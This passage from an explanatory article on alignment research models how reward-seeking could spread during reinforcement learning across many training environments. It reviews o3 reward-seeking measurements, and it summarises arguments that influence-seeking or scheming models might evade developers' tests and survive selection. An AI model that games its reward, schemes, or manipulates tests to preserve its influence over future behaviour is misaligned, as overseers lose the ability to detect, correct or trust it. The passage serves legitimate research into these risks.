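- L is the average reward of the other answers, which rely on a skill specific to that environment.

The average reward is then

J = pS + (1 − p)L

Training can change all three numbers. Since each lies between 0 and 1, it is convenient to work with their log-odds, which have no limits. Let u, v and w be the log-odds of p, S and L, so that u = log(p/(1 − p)), for example. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, they change at the rates

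du/dt = a p(1 − p)(S − L)

dv/dt = b p S(1 − S)

dw/dt = c (1 − p) L(1 − L)

The constants a, b and c are *learnabilities*, which determine how readily training changes each quantity. In the first equation, reward-seeking spreads if it earns more than the alternative (S > L). Soubki and colleagues showed that a trait can also spread by hitchhiking, without itself helping to earn reward. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so while reward-seeking is rare, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill. Reward-seeking therefore has to become common before the local skill catches up.

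Training on more environments can favor reward-seeking. A model that learns to reason about its grader more often in one environment may start to do so in others, while skill at one puzzle may be useless for the next. In the simplest case, all environments are alike, the habit of reward-seeking transfers completely between them, and neither skill transfers. Training on N environments at once then replaces a with Na and leaves b and c unchanged.

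As an invented case, let a, b and c all be 1. Suppose that 1% of answers are reward-seeking at the start, and that these earn 0.5 on average while the others earn 0.1. Solving the equations gives the following shares of reward-seeking answers:

| Environments | After 3 units of training time | After 6 units | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | close to 0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 1.8% | close to 0%, after a peak of about 3.5% |
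| 40 | 1.8% | 7% | close to 100% |

With 1 or 20 environments, the local skill reaches a reward of about 0.5 after 13 units. From then on, the other answers earn more than the reward-seeking ones, which die out. With 40 environments, reward-seeking takes over while the local skill earns only about 0.2. Reward-seeking then gets most of the practice, and the local skill nearly stops improving.

The outcome changes at about 28 environments. If only 0.1% of answers are reward-seeking at the start, it changes at about 280, and at 0.01%, at about 2,800. The post's "scaling law" is this relationship, in which a trait that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments, giving a straight line on a log-log graph. The initial share depends on the starting model, whose influence Geodesic studied with its own toy models.

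### What the toy model takes for granted

The scaling law depends on how fast rare behavior grows under the assumed update rule. The factor p(1 − p) in the first equation slows the growth of uncommon behavior, and adding environments compensates for this. In the replicator equation, the log-odds grow without this factor. If we remove the factor from the first equation and leave the other two equations unchanged, three environments are enough for reward-seeking to win, instead of 2,800, even when it starts at 0.01%.

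The post also simulates environments that differ from one another, with randomly varied learnabilities and starting values and greater transfer between similar environments. With as many as 10,000 environments, reward-seeking again needed more diversity to win when it was rarer. This result assumes that reward-seeking earns more on average at the start and transfers at least as well as the local skills. If either assumption is false for real models, more diversity might not favor reward-seeking.

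Several of the model's simplifications could affect the result in either direction. The model assumes that practice at a task does not improve reward-seeking answers to that task, but a programmer who wants a high score also benefits from knowing how to program. The post notes that correcting this would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. However, a commenter pointed out that reasoning about the grader takes effort. If reward-seeking answers depend on the local skill anyway, training may not favor the extra reasoning.

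The post recommends testing the equations on small models before applying them to large training runs. Researchers could train a model to reason about reward more often than usual, so they don't have to wait for the habit to appear. They could then measure how much the reasoning helps in each environment, how well it transfers, and whether it spreads as the equations predict.

### A trend and its destination

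The runs with 20 and 40 environments have opposite outcomes, but reward-seeking rises in both for at least the first six units of training time. Someone who examined saved versions of the 20-environment model from that period could correctly report an upward trend but would be wrong to conclude that longer training would produce a reward-seeker.

Grafen's Link 3 has the same limitation, because it gives the direction of change for one step, and that direction can reverse later, as it does in the toy model when L overtakes S. Link 4 describes an end point, but a training run that is still changing the model does not meet its conditions.

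Even if training did reach such a point, Link 4 would describe only how much reward the model earns, not why. The average reward approaches 1 in both runs, with 20 environments because the local skills become nearly perfect, and with 40 because the reward-seeking answers do. Both runs are heading toward an as-if maximizer of reward, but only the one trained on 40 environments pursues reward.

The o3 measurements are evidence of a trend in this sense. In the promise-breaking test, the gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and it can't exceed 100. We don't know whether it would have kept rising, leveled off or fallen as the model got better at programming.

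### Diversity at a fixed budget

In the toy model, each added environment contributes its own updates, so adding environments also adds training. Someone could therefore ask whether diversity matters or only the total amount of training.

In the toy model, diversity does matter. If 40 environments share the updates that one environment used to receive, each local skill gets a fortieth of the practice, but reward-seeking still benefits from every update because it transfers. The 40-environment run therefore follows the same course as in the table but takes forty times as long. After 120 units of training time, 1.8% of its answers are reward-seeking, compared with about 0.7% if all 120 units had gone to a single environment.

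In either case, a developer who stopped at 120 units would still have a model that rarely sought reward. A developer who found a low rate of reward-seeking in a diverse run could not assume that the rate would stay low with twice as much training.

To find out whether real training runs behave like this, researchers need to measure what makes a trait spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that can be compared and tested, and the researchers checked it against several reinforcement learning setups. If developers could tell which pressure was spreading an unwanted trait,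 they could change that part of training instead of penalizing the trait wherever they noticed it.

### Selection by developers

Developers' decisions, as well as reward, determine which models come into use. Developers test their models and may retrain or discard one whose behavior worries them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 sequel to the behavioral selection model, uses this to argue that training and those decisions together may not converge on reward-seeking models.

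The post begins with two reasons to expect reward-seekers. Their aim is general, and it needs less reasoning than a schemer's. The post adds that training may remove a schemer's extra reasoning if the model never needs it. But other aims share these advantages.

Another is to maximize the *return* on each action. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action at time t is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

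G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a model can have a reward of 3 now or a reward of 4 at the next step. If γ is 0.5, the returns are 3 and 2, so a model that seeks return takes the 3. A model that seeks the highest total reward for the episode waits for the 4. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is common for language models, and there is no discounting, the two aims lead to the same actions, so training can't favor either. The difference could still matter for safety. A model whose aim covers only its current action has less reason to coordinate that action with its later ones in a long plan to gain power.

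A third possibility is an *influence-seeker*, which acts to keep affecting how the model behaves after training, even if that means getting less reward. Developers could probably get a simple reward-seeker to reveal itself by credibly offering it reward, but an influence-seeker would refuse.

Suppose reward-seekers earn an average reward of 1 in training and influence-seekers earn 0.99. Reward alone would slightly favor reward-seekers. But if developers' tests eliminate nine out of ten reward-seekers and no influence-seekers, then from 100 models of each kind, 10 reward-seekers and 100 influence-seekers will reach users. Training against the test results also risks producing schemers, or reward-seekers that no longer believe developers' offers, and either could pass the same tests.

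The strength of this selection depends on how developers use their tests. Rejecting an occasional bad model is weak selection compared with reinforcement learning, because a company chooses among only a few finished models, while a single training run can compare the rewards of thousands of answers. The selection becomes much stronger if developers repeatedly train models until the warning signs disappear. Redwood Research worries that competition will push developers to do this, because the alternatives are to release a visibly misaligned model or to fall behind.

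The argument is a hypothesis about motivations, and no experiment supports it. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. A model with the motivations developers intend can also earn close to the maximum reward, particularly if developers narrow the difference between the behavior they want and the behavior they reward.

The o3 experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes graders reward, whether it values their approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. An influence-seeker that expected graders to decide its future would also do what it believed they reward. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to teach a model that an action would earn a high reward now but lead developers to replace the model, then see which consequence determined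 its choice.
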